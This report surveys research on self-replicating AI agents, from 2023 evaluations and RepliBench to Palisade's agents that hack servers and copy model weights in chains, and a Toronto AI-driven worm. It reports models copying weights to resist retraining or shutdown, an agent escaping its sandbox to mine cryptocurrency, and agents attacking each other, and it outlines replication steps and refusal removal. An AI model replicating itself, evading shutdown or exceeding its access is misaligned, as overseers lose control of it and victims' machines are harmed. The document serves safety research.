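# Self-Replicating AI Agents and Autonomous Machines with Removable Safety Limits

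## What self-replicating agents and removable safeguards are

A self-replicating AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that can set up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. A removable safeguard is a safety limit that someone who has the system, such as a model on a hard disk or a drone in a garage, can turn off, alter or leave out. The two subjects come from different fields, computer security and the regulation of machines, but in both cases the maker may be unable to switch the system off once it has left their possession, and the people it harms may struggle to find out who should be held responsible.

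### Models, weights and agents

A language model takes in text and produces more text. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, a file of numbers, and anyone who has that file can run the model. The weights of one version of Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, take up about 119 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it usually requires graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran that Qwen model on two data-centre GPUs that rent for $5 to $8 an hour, and smaller Qwen models on a single GPU at $1 to $2.

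Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send text to the model and get text back. Others publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone may download, run and alter. The developer can later take down the download page but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

On its own, a model only produces text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands and take many steps towards a goal. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes down its chosen action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then chooses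 again.

The harness can considerably affect how well a model performs. Small models did poorly in earlier tests of hacking and replication, which *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) attributes mainly to missing knowledge rather than weak reasoning. A harness that supplied the right facts when they were needed closed much of the gap. A model that does poorly with one harness might therefore do better with another, even with the same weights. Kinniment and colleagues had given the same warning about their own results three years earlier.

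### What an agent needs in order to spread

To spread without its maker's help, an agent has to get access to a computer, copy itself onto it, start the copy, and keep the copy running while people try to remove it.

A self-replicating agent can buy the computing power it needs or steal it. Kinniment and colleagues at the evaluation group METR described a hypothetical agent that earns money, by freelance work or by crime, and spends it on computers. They called this set of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation", and included in it the ability to notice that a plan is failing and try a different one. Guan and colleagues built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from computer to computer. It steals computing power by running its model on the machines it has broken into, so each further infection costs the attacker nothing.

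*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists the weights, the application code and the software environment in which they run as the parts of a complete copy. For a closed model, the weights are the hardest part to copy because the agent would first have to get them out of its developer's servers. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats getting the weights out as a separate ability, alongside deploying on new machines, obtaining resources and persisting. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left it out because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if someone leaked or stole the weights. This obstacle does not exist for open-weight models, and in some of the runs by Air and colleagues the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them across.

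Air and colleagues used two standards for whether a copy had started successfully. They counted a run as successful once the replica, the copy that the agent had set up, answered requests. For chains, they applied a stricter test, in which the replica also had to set up another replica. Each such step from one machine to the next is a hop. A replica that runs but cannot make the next hop may do damage on its own machine, but the chain ends with it.

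AI agents differ most from older worms in how they survive. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, relied on a fixed set of software flaws, so patching those flaws stopped it. It also contained an accidental kill switch that halted the attack after seven hours (Halstead and Righetti, 2026, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*). The worm that Guan and colleagues built works out an approach for each target, so patching one flaw blocks only one route. Its model also runs on several captured machines at once, so removing one leaves it running on the others.

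An agent needs all of these abilities together, so passing a test of each one separately does not prove that a model can replicate on its own. The AI Security Institute argues that a model that fails some of these component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own.

### Rogue replication and its two starting points

In 2024 METR named the danger "rogue replication". According to Air and colleagues, METR's threat model (a structured account of how a capability could lead to harm) treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Air and colleagues distinguish two ways rogue replication could start. A person could release a self-replicating agent on purpose, or an agent could begin copying itself without being told to.

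A deliberate release requires only capability, meaning that the agent can replicate when told to. Criminals and state-backed groups already use self-spreading malware and have obvious reasons to want better versions. Replication without instruction also requires propensity, meaning that the agent tries to replicate unprompted, and there is less evidence of this. In controlled tests, frontier models have sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere, for instance after researchers told them that they would be replaced. But according to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempt in its evaluations by the end of 2025, even as measured capability rose steeply.

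They argue that concern is still warranted because of how companies train agents. Developers reward agents for finishing longer and longer tasks, and an agent that stays running and controls more resources finishes more of them, so training might instil something like a drive for self-preservation. Tests so far neither confirm this prediction nor rule it out. A closed model acting without instructions would also have to extract its weights and find hardware big enough to run them. Deliberate release looks like the more immediate threat for now, though hardware becomes less of a barrier as small models improve.

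Some cases would fit neither description neatly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that an organisation deployed for an ordinary task and believes it has shut down. Copies persist as a "shadow population", using resources and acting without authorisation. Nobody released a worm, and the original deployment was legitimate.

### The reproduction number

A population of copies grows when its reproduction number, *R*, is above 1 and dies out when *R* is below 1. *R*, a quantity borrowed from the study of epidemics, is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before it is removed. Mathematicians used it for computer worms long before language models existed. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* defines it as the expected number of infections that a single first infection causes, and counts patching a computer or cutting it off from the network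 as removal. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) applies the same threshold to AI agents.

In the simplest case, if each copy makes new ones at a rate λ per day and defenders remove copies at a rate γ per day, then a copy lasts 1/γ days on average and

*R* = λ / γ.

The same ratio appears in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which counts quarantine and reset as removal. That paper, like *Share-Borne AI Virus*, concerns harmful content or behaviour passing between agents already running, not copied weights, but the arithmetic is the same.

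Suppose a hypothetical agent is spreading on a large network, and each copy makes one new working copy every five days. If defenders find and wipe a copy after four days on average, *R* is 0.8. A hundred copies then produce eighty successors, those eighty produce sixty-four, and about eleven remain by the tenth generation. If defenders take ten days, *R* is 2. The hundred copies then double each generation, reaching about 100,000 by the tenth, provided that there are still machines to take over. The agent is the same in both cases, and the difference is whether defenders take more or less than five days, the break-even point.

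*Share-Borne AI Virus* also measures how unevenly agents pass on an infection, since a few may account for most of the spread while the majority infect no one. An outbreak with *R* above 1 can then still die out early by chance. *R* also doesn't measure how fast an outbreak grows. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect that a population of replicators on cheap household devices might take days to double. Even growth that slow means *R* is above 1.

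A laboratory result is not enough to estimate *R*, because an agent in the wild must also find machines to copy itself to. In the experiments of Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, which they compare with a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At that rate, a single copy could leave several hundred successors before anyone noticed it. But the researchers had pointed the agent at a deliberately vulnerable machine with suitable GPUs and no defensive layers. Air and colleagues say that finding such machines would likely be the main bottleneck in the wild. Their experiments measured how fast an agent copies itself once it has a target, so λ on the open internet remains unknown.

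### Where a safeguard can sit

The place where a safety limit sits largely decides who can take it away.

A safeguard may be part of the model's weights. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and the weights file stores the effect of that training. Anyone who has the file can train the model further, and Air and colleagues point out that such fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Each holder of an open-weight model can therefore choose whether to keep the safeguard.

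A developer that keeps its weights private can add limits on its own servers, such as screening requests, capping their number or closing an account. Customers can try to get around these limits but can't delete them. The limits apply only to requests that pass through those servers, so they don't constrain a thief who copies the weights. Guan and colleagues call such controls "structurally irrelevant" to a worm that runs an open-weight model on captured machines. The limits may still be worth having. Halstead and Righetti surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters, 17 to 21 in each round, about worms that destroy data. The median respondent in both groups expected less risk from closed models with safeguards than from open-weight release without them. Respondents disagreed widely about how much less, and noted that sophisticated attackers could probably get past the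 safeguards.

In a physical machine, the limit is often in the firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware. A drone's firmware may stop it from flying near airports. The manufacturer can make the firmware hard to alter, and can also remove the limit in an update. But the owner has physical access to the device and can try to remove the limit in private, for as long as they like.

A contract is in one respect the weakest place for a safety limit, because it forbids a use without making it any harder. The maker can agree to waive the term, and the buyer can break it and risk a lawsuit. Someone who stole the system or bought it third-hand may never have agreed to the contract.

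### Three layers of attribution

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lin distinguishes between the machine that carried out an act, the person who set it in motion, and the party ultimately responsible. Lin's example is an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas owned by Karen, who is 84, but George has broken into it from a keyboard in Greece. George is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group is a close friend of a senior Russian security officer, who mentioned over dinner that something at the San Francisco site was causing problems.

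Investigators can use network records to find Karen's machine fairly quickly. To trace the activity further, they need access to that machine, which may require a warrant, or another government's permission if the machine is abroad. Even if they follow the trail to the keyboard in Greece, technical traces alone cannot prove who used it, since someone may have stolen George's login. Firmly identifying George would still leave open whether to blame him, the gang, Russia, China or Greece. Lin thinks there is a plausible case for several of them, and that without an agreed convention the choice depends on policy and politics. For a company's AI agent or a private drone, the final question is more often whom a court or regulator can hold liable.

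Self-replication makes each layer harder. Every captured computer belongs to another victim like Karen. By the third hop, the last human act may be a single command given several machines back, or an instruction to do something quite different. Identifying the model helps little if it is open-weight, because everyone who downloaded it has the same file. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* holds that the acts of stray copies remain attributable to the organisation that first deployed them. This principle is useful when a known company has lost track of its own agent, but not when the person who launched the agent took care to stay hidden.

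Physical machines raise the same difficulty in a more familiar form. Lin compares this to a car that kills a pedestrian, where knowing who owned the car does not establish who was driving. A drone also raises the question of who removed its flight limit, which could have been the pilot, a previous owner or a repair shop.

This report treats software agents and physical machines together because whoever possesses either one can alter it without the maker's consent or knowledge. Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it, and someone who has a drone can tamper with its firmware. But drones do not build more drones, so the reproduction number does not apply to them. Police can take a dangerous drone out of use by seizing it, whereas seizing a server that holds one replica of a software agent leaves all the other replicas running.

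## Tests of whether a model can copy itself, 2023 to 2026

In the first published tests, agents could do only parts of replication. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues gave four simple agents twelve tasks relevant to replication, and the agents completed only the easiest. Google DeepMind and OpenAI later tested their own models similarly, splitting replication into smaller tasks and counting how many a model could do. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the two companies found that Gemini 1.0, o1 and o3-mini could do only a few of the key tasks.

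### The Fudan experiments

Pan's group, at Fudan University in Shanghai, had agents attempt the whole process instead. The group's paper *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024) reported that two agents, one running Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other Alibaba's Qwen2.5, had made working copies of themselves. The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine of ten, according to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue* (2025).

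The 2025 study extended the test to 32 models, all open-weight. Pan and colleagues chose open-weight models because a copy of an agent that runs on a closed model would still depend on the company's servers and would stop if the company shut them down.

Each agent had ten attempts, with no human help and no instructions on how to proceed. An attempt succeeded only if the model and its harness were both running on the target and answering requests, and the copy could keep running without the original. Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from one in ten attempts for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to seven in ten for one with 123 billion. The smaller model can run on a personal computer, and even the best models in the study ranked well below o1 on public leaderboards.

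The agents already had access to the target machine, so their task resembled a system administrator's routine work of installing software. Some agents still succeeded in further trials with missing software, a restricted network or too little disk space. The study is good evidence that an agent can install itself on a machine it can already access, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent could have gained that access itself.

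The two sides set different tasks and used different harnesses, which may explain why weaker models succeeded when stronger ones had apparently failed. The group's project page, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, credits a new technique for drawing out what a model can do. Pan and colleagues complain that the companies published too little about their harnesses to allow a comparison. An outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, accepts that the agents copied themselves onto other file systems. It calls for more work on how much the harness contributes and on which of several possible "red lines" an agent crosses by doing so.

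### RepliBench and the trend to 2025

In April 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that went back to testing separately the abilities a model needs to copy itself. The institute wanted early warning of these abilities because the damage from self-replication might be especially hard to reverse. Black and colleagues tested five frontier models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly.

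The best-known result from RepliBench is easy to misread. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families into which the tasks fall. The score is "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10,

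which reaches 50% when *p* is only about 7%. This is a reasonable way to measure a threat if an agent can fail nine times without consequence. It is a poor guide to whether an agent would get through a long series of steps in which one mistake could give it away. Results also varied by type of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o doing well at obtaining computing power and less evenly elsewhere.

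Air and colleagues report that replication capability, by the Institute's measure, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. If the figure is an average over separate tasks, as in RepliBench, it isn't the chance that a model can replicate itself. An agent that needs to complete four independent steps, with a 60% chance at each, would complete all four about 13% of the time.

The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) rates the 2025 Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. It calls the evidence overall speculative and conflicting. The two results conflict less than this implies, because the Fudan agents did one part of the job, on a machine they could already access, while RepliBench tested many parts separately. A model could therefore pass the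 Fudan test and still fall short on RepliBench. The review is right that neither study shows an agent overcoming a realistic series of challenges, such as acquiring resources and evading detection, without help.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published an experiment that combined two parts of self-replication. Their agents had to break into a server and then install a working copy of a model on it, without human help.

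The researchers tracked eight milestones in each run. Four were steps in breaking into the target machine: finding its web application, obtaining login details, logging in, and gaining full control. The other four were steps in copying the model: finding its files, transferring the weights, starting the copy, and getting an answer from it.

Air and colleagues tested four open-weight Qwen models, three successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The Qwen agents copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to theirs, so the researchers had them copy the weights of the largest Qwen model instead. The closed models were included to estimate how well open-weight models might do once they catch up.

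| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | All runs | Runs without a refusal | Working replicas | Success, refusals left out | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
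| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The replication rates that Air and colleagues put forward exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This makes little difference for Opus 4.6, which produced a replica in 29 of the 36 runs without a refusal (81%) and 29 of all 40 runs (about 73%). The largest Qwen model refused far more often, so its 9 replicas are 19% of the 47 runs without a refusal but only 7% of all 124 runs.

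Someone who holds a model's weights can train the refusals out, so the higher rate better indicates what a determined attacker could get from an open-weight model. The lower rate is closer to what happens when a person gives the task once to the model as its developer released it. The refusals were also inconsistent. In later rounds of the experiment, against other targets, the same Qwen model refused in none of 114 runs and then in 78% of 421.

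Some of the gaps in the table may be due to chance because the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the largest Qwen model, leaving out refusals, is about 10% to 33%, and for the smaller Qwen3.6-27B it is about 22% to 47%, so the smaller model may not be better. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is much too large to be chance, since the interval for Opus 4 ends at about 18% and the one for Opus 4.6 starts at about 65%.

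Nearly all of that improvement came after the break-in, in the second half of the task. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working replica in 2. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time. It transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs and started the model in 26, but only 6 of those models answered a request. Opus 4.6 transferred the weights in 35 of 36 runs and got an answer from the model in 29. GPT-5 had broken in on 45 of 47 attempts but never started the model. The break-in was easy by design, so the more informative result is that within nine months Anthropic's models went from usually failing to usually succeeding at the fiddly work of getting a large model to run on an unfamiliar machine. Both companies have since released newer models, so these rates probably understate what current ones can do.

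Most of the Qwen agents' failures came at a different point. In their set-up, the agent that had broken in was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying. The largest Qwen model gained full control in 30 of 47 runs, but the second agent started in only 15 of those. Air and colleagues attributed most of the failures after that point to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room for text. They had not tuned the harness for any of these models, and they expect a better one would raise the success rate.

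### Chains of copies

The researchers then tested whether a replica could make another. They saved the state in which the agent had left a captured machine and started an attack on a new target from there. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs at the second hop and, at the third, in 6% of the runs without a refusal. With the 19% success rate at the first hop, this means a chain with one attempt at each hop would complete all three about once in a thousand tries.

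But a copy can make more than one attempt. At a 6% success rate, it needs about seventeen attempts to produce one successor on average, which gives a reproduction number of 1, the break-even point. If each attempt took an hour, this would take less than a day. The calculation assumes that the copy keeps finding targets as weak as these and that the defender does not notice sixteen failures. Both assumptions favor the agent.

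In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a rented machine in Canada and then left it alone. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, exploiting a different security flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop. The researchers stopped it while the last replica was still running and able to continue. They had set up the machines in advance so that each led to the next, and one completed chain is not enough to estimate a success rate. Still, the replicas worked on ordinary rented servers from several companies as well as inside one laboratory computer.

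Palisade also built a public simulator that uses the measured times and success rates to project a larger outbreak. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes one scenario in which Opus produces 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, with the number doubling about every 53 minutes. The scenario assumes an unlimited supply of targets. It also does not account for the fact that Opus installed Qwen in the experiment. Qwen succeeds much less often, so the second generation would spread more slowly than the first. The figure makes more sense as a forecast for a future open-weight model that is as capable as Opus 4.6 and has many undefended servers to attack.

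### Objections to the Palisade results

The most serious objection, which Air and colleagues raise themselves, is that the targets were easy to break into. They wrote the web applications, gave each one a single easy flaw, and left out the firewalls and intrusion detection that a real company might have. The applications also exposed login details for the whole machine, which real ones rarely do. Air and colleagues reply that flaws of these types turn up regularly in real software, that other research is already improving the ability to break in, and that their main contribution is the copying that follows. The reply is fair, but it leaves the 81% as very weak evidence of how often an agent would get into a defended server.

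*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, partly fills this gap. It tested 19 models on breaking into servers, but not on copying themselves. Many of the researchers are also at Fudan. They took 30 publicly documented flaws in real free and open-source software and built 300 target servers, each running one flawed service alongside one or three sound ones. The agent received only the server's network address and had to work out which service was vulnerable. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3% and rose with the model's general ability, so the better models can evidently exploit flaws that were not planted for them. Frontier models failed mostly because their tools were inadequate or they used them clumsily. Luo and colleagues caution that their servers had no active defences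 or decoys, and that control of one machine is only the first step of a serious attack.

Palisade also told its agents which machine to attack. Air and colleagues say they did this to keep the experiment within bounds, and that the agent still had to find the flaw and decide how to exploit it. They concede that finding targets across the internet would probably require a better harness.

Hardware further limits the choice of victims, because only a small share of servers reachable from the internet have the graphics processors that a replica needs. Air and colleagues respond that capable models are getting smaller and more organisations are installing such processors. Both trends are real, but the objection still holds for now, at least for models of this size.

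Outside experts who spoke to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also doubted that such an agent could spread unseen, because moving the largest Qwen model's 119 gigabytes of weights around a monitored company network should look suspicious. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thought that the most powerful models could not feasibly replicate because they need so much hardware. Air and colleagues accept that the transfers are visible in principle, but point out that moving large models between machines is routine wherever people work with AI, and that their agents set up each replica differently, which leaves defenders no fixed pattern to look for. Their argument is persuasive because the servers that could host a replica are mostly ones where such traffic is normal. Defenders would be more likely to notice the transfer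 on an ordinary office network, but few machines there could run the model.

Watkins also objected that the agents had done nothing new, since each step was fairly standard hacking. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called the result a worm "with a planner attached". Air and colleagues claim to be the first to have had an agent carry out the whole sequence and its replicas repeat it, but they do not claim to have found new hacking techniques. Casanova-Mazet agreed that the speed of improvement over twelve months was new. Watkins concluded that criminals who use agents to speed up familiar attacks are a more pressing concern than a model roaming the internet on its own. Nothing in the paper gives reason to disagree, and a month after it appeared Guan and colleagues tested that kind of tool in an isolated network.

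### Exact copies and copies that vary

In all of these experiments the agent copied a file, and a copied file is identical to the original. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) distinguishes this from reproduction in which offspring differ from their parent and pass on the differences. Only the second kind can evolve by natural selection, which requires inherited variation. A language model could reproduce with variation by writing out a program that trains a new model from scratch on the program's own text. The new model learns to write out the same program, but it sometimes makes a mistake because language models choose each piece of their output partly at random. If the program still works, the next generation inherits the mistake as a mutation.

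Hintze got tiny models to copy themselves. In a population of 100 models that each started with roughly 27,000 parameters, the share of offspring that were exact copies of their parent rose from 5.5% to 92% over sixteen generations, because accurate copiers left more descendants that worked. In another experiment, the models passed on their weights directly, with small random mutations. Most populations at the highest mutation rate died out. Twelve survived by disabling the line of code that made the mutations, then copied themselves exactly and stopped evolving.

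Reproduction by training, in which a new model learns from an existing model's output, is still far too expensive for models large enough to be dangerous. Hintze trained a new model on the output of Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models in general use. After about two days on a data-centre processor, the new model had recovered around a third of Qwen3-0.6B's advantage over guessing on standard tests. A population of agents that spread by copying their weights would therefore not evolve as bacteria do. Its behaviour could still change, because an agent with fixed weights can choose a different plan for each machine, and a person could retrain one copy and release it again.

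### Whether models try to replicate unprompted

The tests described so far measured whether agents could replicate when researchers told them to. There is less evidence on whether agents tend to replicate without being told to, and it is harder to interpret.

Models made no spontaneous attempts to copy themselves in the AI Security Institute's evaluations, which is somewhat reassuring. If being able to self-replicate were enough to make models try, some attempts should have started to appear as measured capability rose from 5% to 60%. But the result covers only the situations the Institute set up, and an agent with a short task and no reason to expect a shutdown has little to gain from copying itself.

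Other researchers have given agents a reason to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Pan and colleagues gave agents an unrelated task and let them come across signs that humans meant to shut them down. Some copied themselves to survive and finish the task. In another test, Pan and colleagues told the agents not to let anyone terminate them, so that test measured only their ability to avoid shutdown.

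These experiments establish that a model can arrive at self-replication as a means to some other end, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the circumstances to bring it out. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* made a similar distinction for replication and other abilities that a model might use to escape control. It reported that researchers had seen rudimentary forms of these abilities in particular laboratory settings, but that systems in actual use did not consistently show them, and that models that did usually failed in basic ways or were caught.

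*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried to get closer to ordinary use by testing 21 models on realistic jobs, such as balancing the load on a computer system, where an agent sometimes should make more copies of itself. The researchers measured how often the agents made more copies than the job required, and how far this went. According to Air and colleagues, over half of the models attempted to replicate when operational demands put them under pressure. An agent that starts too many copies on a system it is supposed to manage hasn't escaped, and its operator can still delete them. But unwanted replication in a company would probably happen this way, as a side effect of a legitimate task, and it wouldn't require a desire to survive.

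Some agents also appear to have seized resources or attacked rivals without being told to. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study by researchers linked to Alibaba, in which an experimental agent got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. In August 2026 Anthropic described a test in which three groups of Claude agents shared one virtual machine, and each group had orders to translate the same software into a different programming language. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) recounts that the groups got in each other's way and began to attack one another for control of the workspace. Nobody at Anthropic had expected this, but the agents were following conflicting orders that the researchers had given them. Malware that an agent writes is also different from a copy of the agent, because even if it spreads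 from machine to machine, it has no model to plan its next move unless someone builds one in.

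## An AI-driven computer worm in a closed network, June 2026

An ordinary computer worm searches a network for machines with a flaw that lets it run commands on them. It breaks in and starts a copy of itself, which repeats the process. Each new infection requires almost nothing from the attacker. But the worm's author has to choose its attacks in advance, so even a worm with several attacks is limited to a fixed list. Once enough owners install a patch, an update that repairs the flaw, the worm runs out of machines to infect.

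WannaCry and NotPetya, which may be the two costliest cyberattacks ever, both spread in 2017 using attack code that the US National Security Agency developed. The Shadow Brokers group leaked the code in April, and both worms appeared within two months. WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 machines in 150 countries, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026), and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it also did severe harm elsewhere. Halstead and Righetti estimate the losses at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. A patch for the flaw that both worms exploited had been available for months before either attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

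Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to another such worm is writing the attack code. The code has to work against widely used software, give the attacker a high level of control, and require no action by the user. Few people can write it. Guan and colleagues, a team led by Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto, built a worm that doesn't need such code.

### An attack worked out for each target

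The Toronto worm uses a language model to examine each machine it reaches, look for a weakness and write an attack. If the attack fails, the model tries something else. The worm looks only for weaknesses that are publicly known or that come from careless set-up, such as the same password used on two machines, which a software update can't fix.

The worm is also designed to take its computing power from its victims. The researchers used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, which they don't name. It fits on a single data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. When the worm captures a machine with such a GPU, it is supposed to start its own copy of the model there. Captured machines without one, such as printers and cameras, run only the harness and send their requests to a machine that can run the model. The worm therefore needs only a few GPU machines to attack many without GPUs, whereas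 every replica in the experiments by Air and colleagues needed its own GPU.

### Results of the 15 runs

The test network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and connected devices, running Linux or Windows. The researchers gave each one at least one weakness of a kind found in real companies. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from a single attacking machine, gave it no information about the network's layout, and left it alone for seven days. Because the worm could rewrite its own code, they didn't trust its logs and used a separate program to check each machine for signs of a takeover or a copy of the worm.

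| Stage | Hosts per run, on average | Share of all 33 hosts | Share of hosts that passed the previous stage | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the weakness | 31.3 | 95% | – | 82% |
| Took over the host | 23.1 | 70% | 74% | 44% |
| Started a copy there | 20.4 | 62% | 88% | – |

The copies reached an average of 5.1 generations from the attacking machine, and seven in two of the runs.

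The widely repeated claim that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network is slightly wrong. Guan and colleagues make this claim, and Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm …*, likewise says the worm broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines. But the worm exploited 23.1 of the 33 hosts, which is 70%. The 73.8% figure counts only the 31.3 hosts whose weakness the worm had found. The Hacker News (2026) comes closer, describing the figure as a share of the hosts that the worm actively targeted. The error is small, but it makes the step from takeover to copying look harder than it was, because the researchers' 61.8% figure for copying is a share of all 33 hosts.

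The success rates per attempt are lower than the rates per host because when one copy of the worm failed against a host, another could try again later. Pooling all attempts also gives the most weight to the hardest hosts, since they receive the most attempts. Suppose the worm captures one host on the first attempt and another on the fifth. It has succeeded in two of six attempts, or 33%. Averaging the two hosts' separate rates, 100% and 20%, gives 60%. The success rate per host is 100%, because the worm captured both.

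In the experiment, 44% of all attempts to take over a host succeeded. When Guan and colleagues averaged the success rates for individual hosts, they got 52% for documented software flaws and 55% for more general weaknesses. By the end of the week, the worm had taken over 74% of the hosts whose weakness it had found.

In *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark multiplies success rates of about 80%, 53% and 88% for the three stages and gets about 37% for a complete attack. The 53% is an average over hosts. Using the rate per attempt, 44%, gives between about 32% and 39%, depending on whether that rate includes attempts that failed to find the weakness. By any of these estimates, most individual attacks failed, and the worm spread because it had a week to repeat them.

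In about two-thirds of the failed takeovers, the model correctly identified the weakness and chose a suitable technique but made mistakes in the attack code. The worm did best against Linux machines and worst against web applications, Windows machines and targets that required a stolen password. Newer open-weight models should make fewer coding mistakes, so a worm built the same way today would probably do better.

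Three of the hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up published advisories, and it gained full control of these hosts in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three flaws, though, the material it looked up included instructions for the attack. The result therefore shows that the worm can follow published instructions, which is easier than devising an attack from a description of the flaw alone. That ability may still be enough to do harm, since The Hacker News reports that attackers were exploiting one of the three flaws within ten hours of its disclosure.

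The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The number of copies grew at a roughly constant rate before levelling off, whereas an outbreak in a large population speeds up as it grows. One likely reason is that new copies added no computing power.

### What the experiment left out

Guan and colleagues had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so they ran the model on a shared pool of processors outside the test network. None of the captured machines ran the model, so every copy made in the main runs was of the harness without the weights. The researchers acknowledge that this setup may have made the worm spread faster than one starting from a single GPU.

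The researchers tested the missing step, setting up the model on a captured machine, separately on the five hosts designated for GPUs. The agent began with full control of the host, so it did not have to break in. It got both the model and a new copy of itself running in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). When it only had to start a copy that used the shared pool, it succeeded in 30 of 32. There is good evidence that the worm can spread through a network and fairly good evidence that it can set up its model on a captured machine, but none of the 15 runs combined the two. A month earlier, Air and colleagues had run a chain of copies that did combine them, on machines prepared in advance.

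The researchers also gave the model prepared tools for copying itself, because it kept making errors when it wrote the installation commands. The 88% success rate measures the model and those tools together.

The network was easy to attack. Every host had a weakness, and the researchers supplied login details for two hosts. The hosts ran no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection, and each could reach every other.

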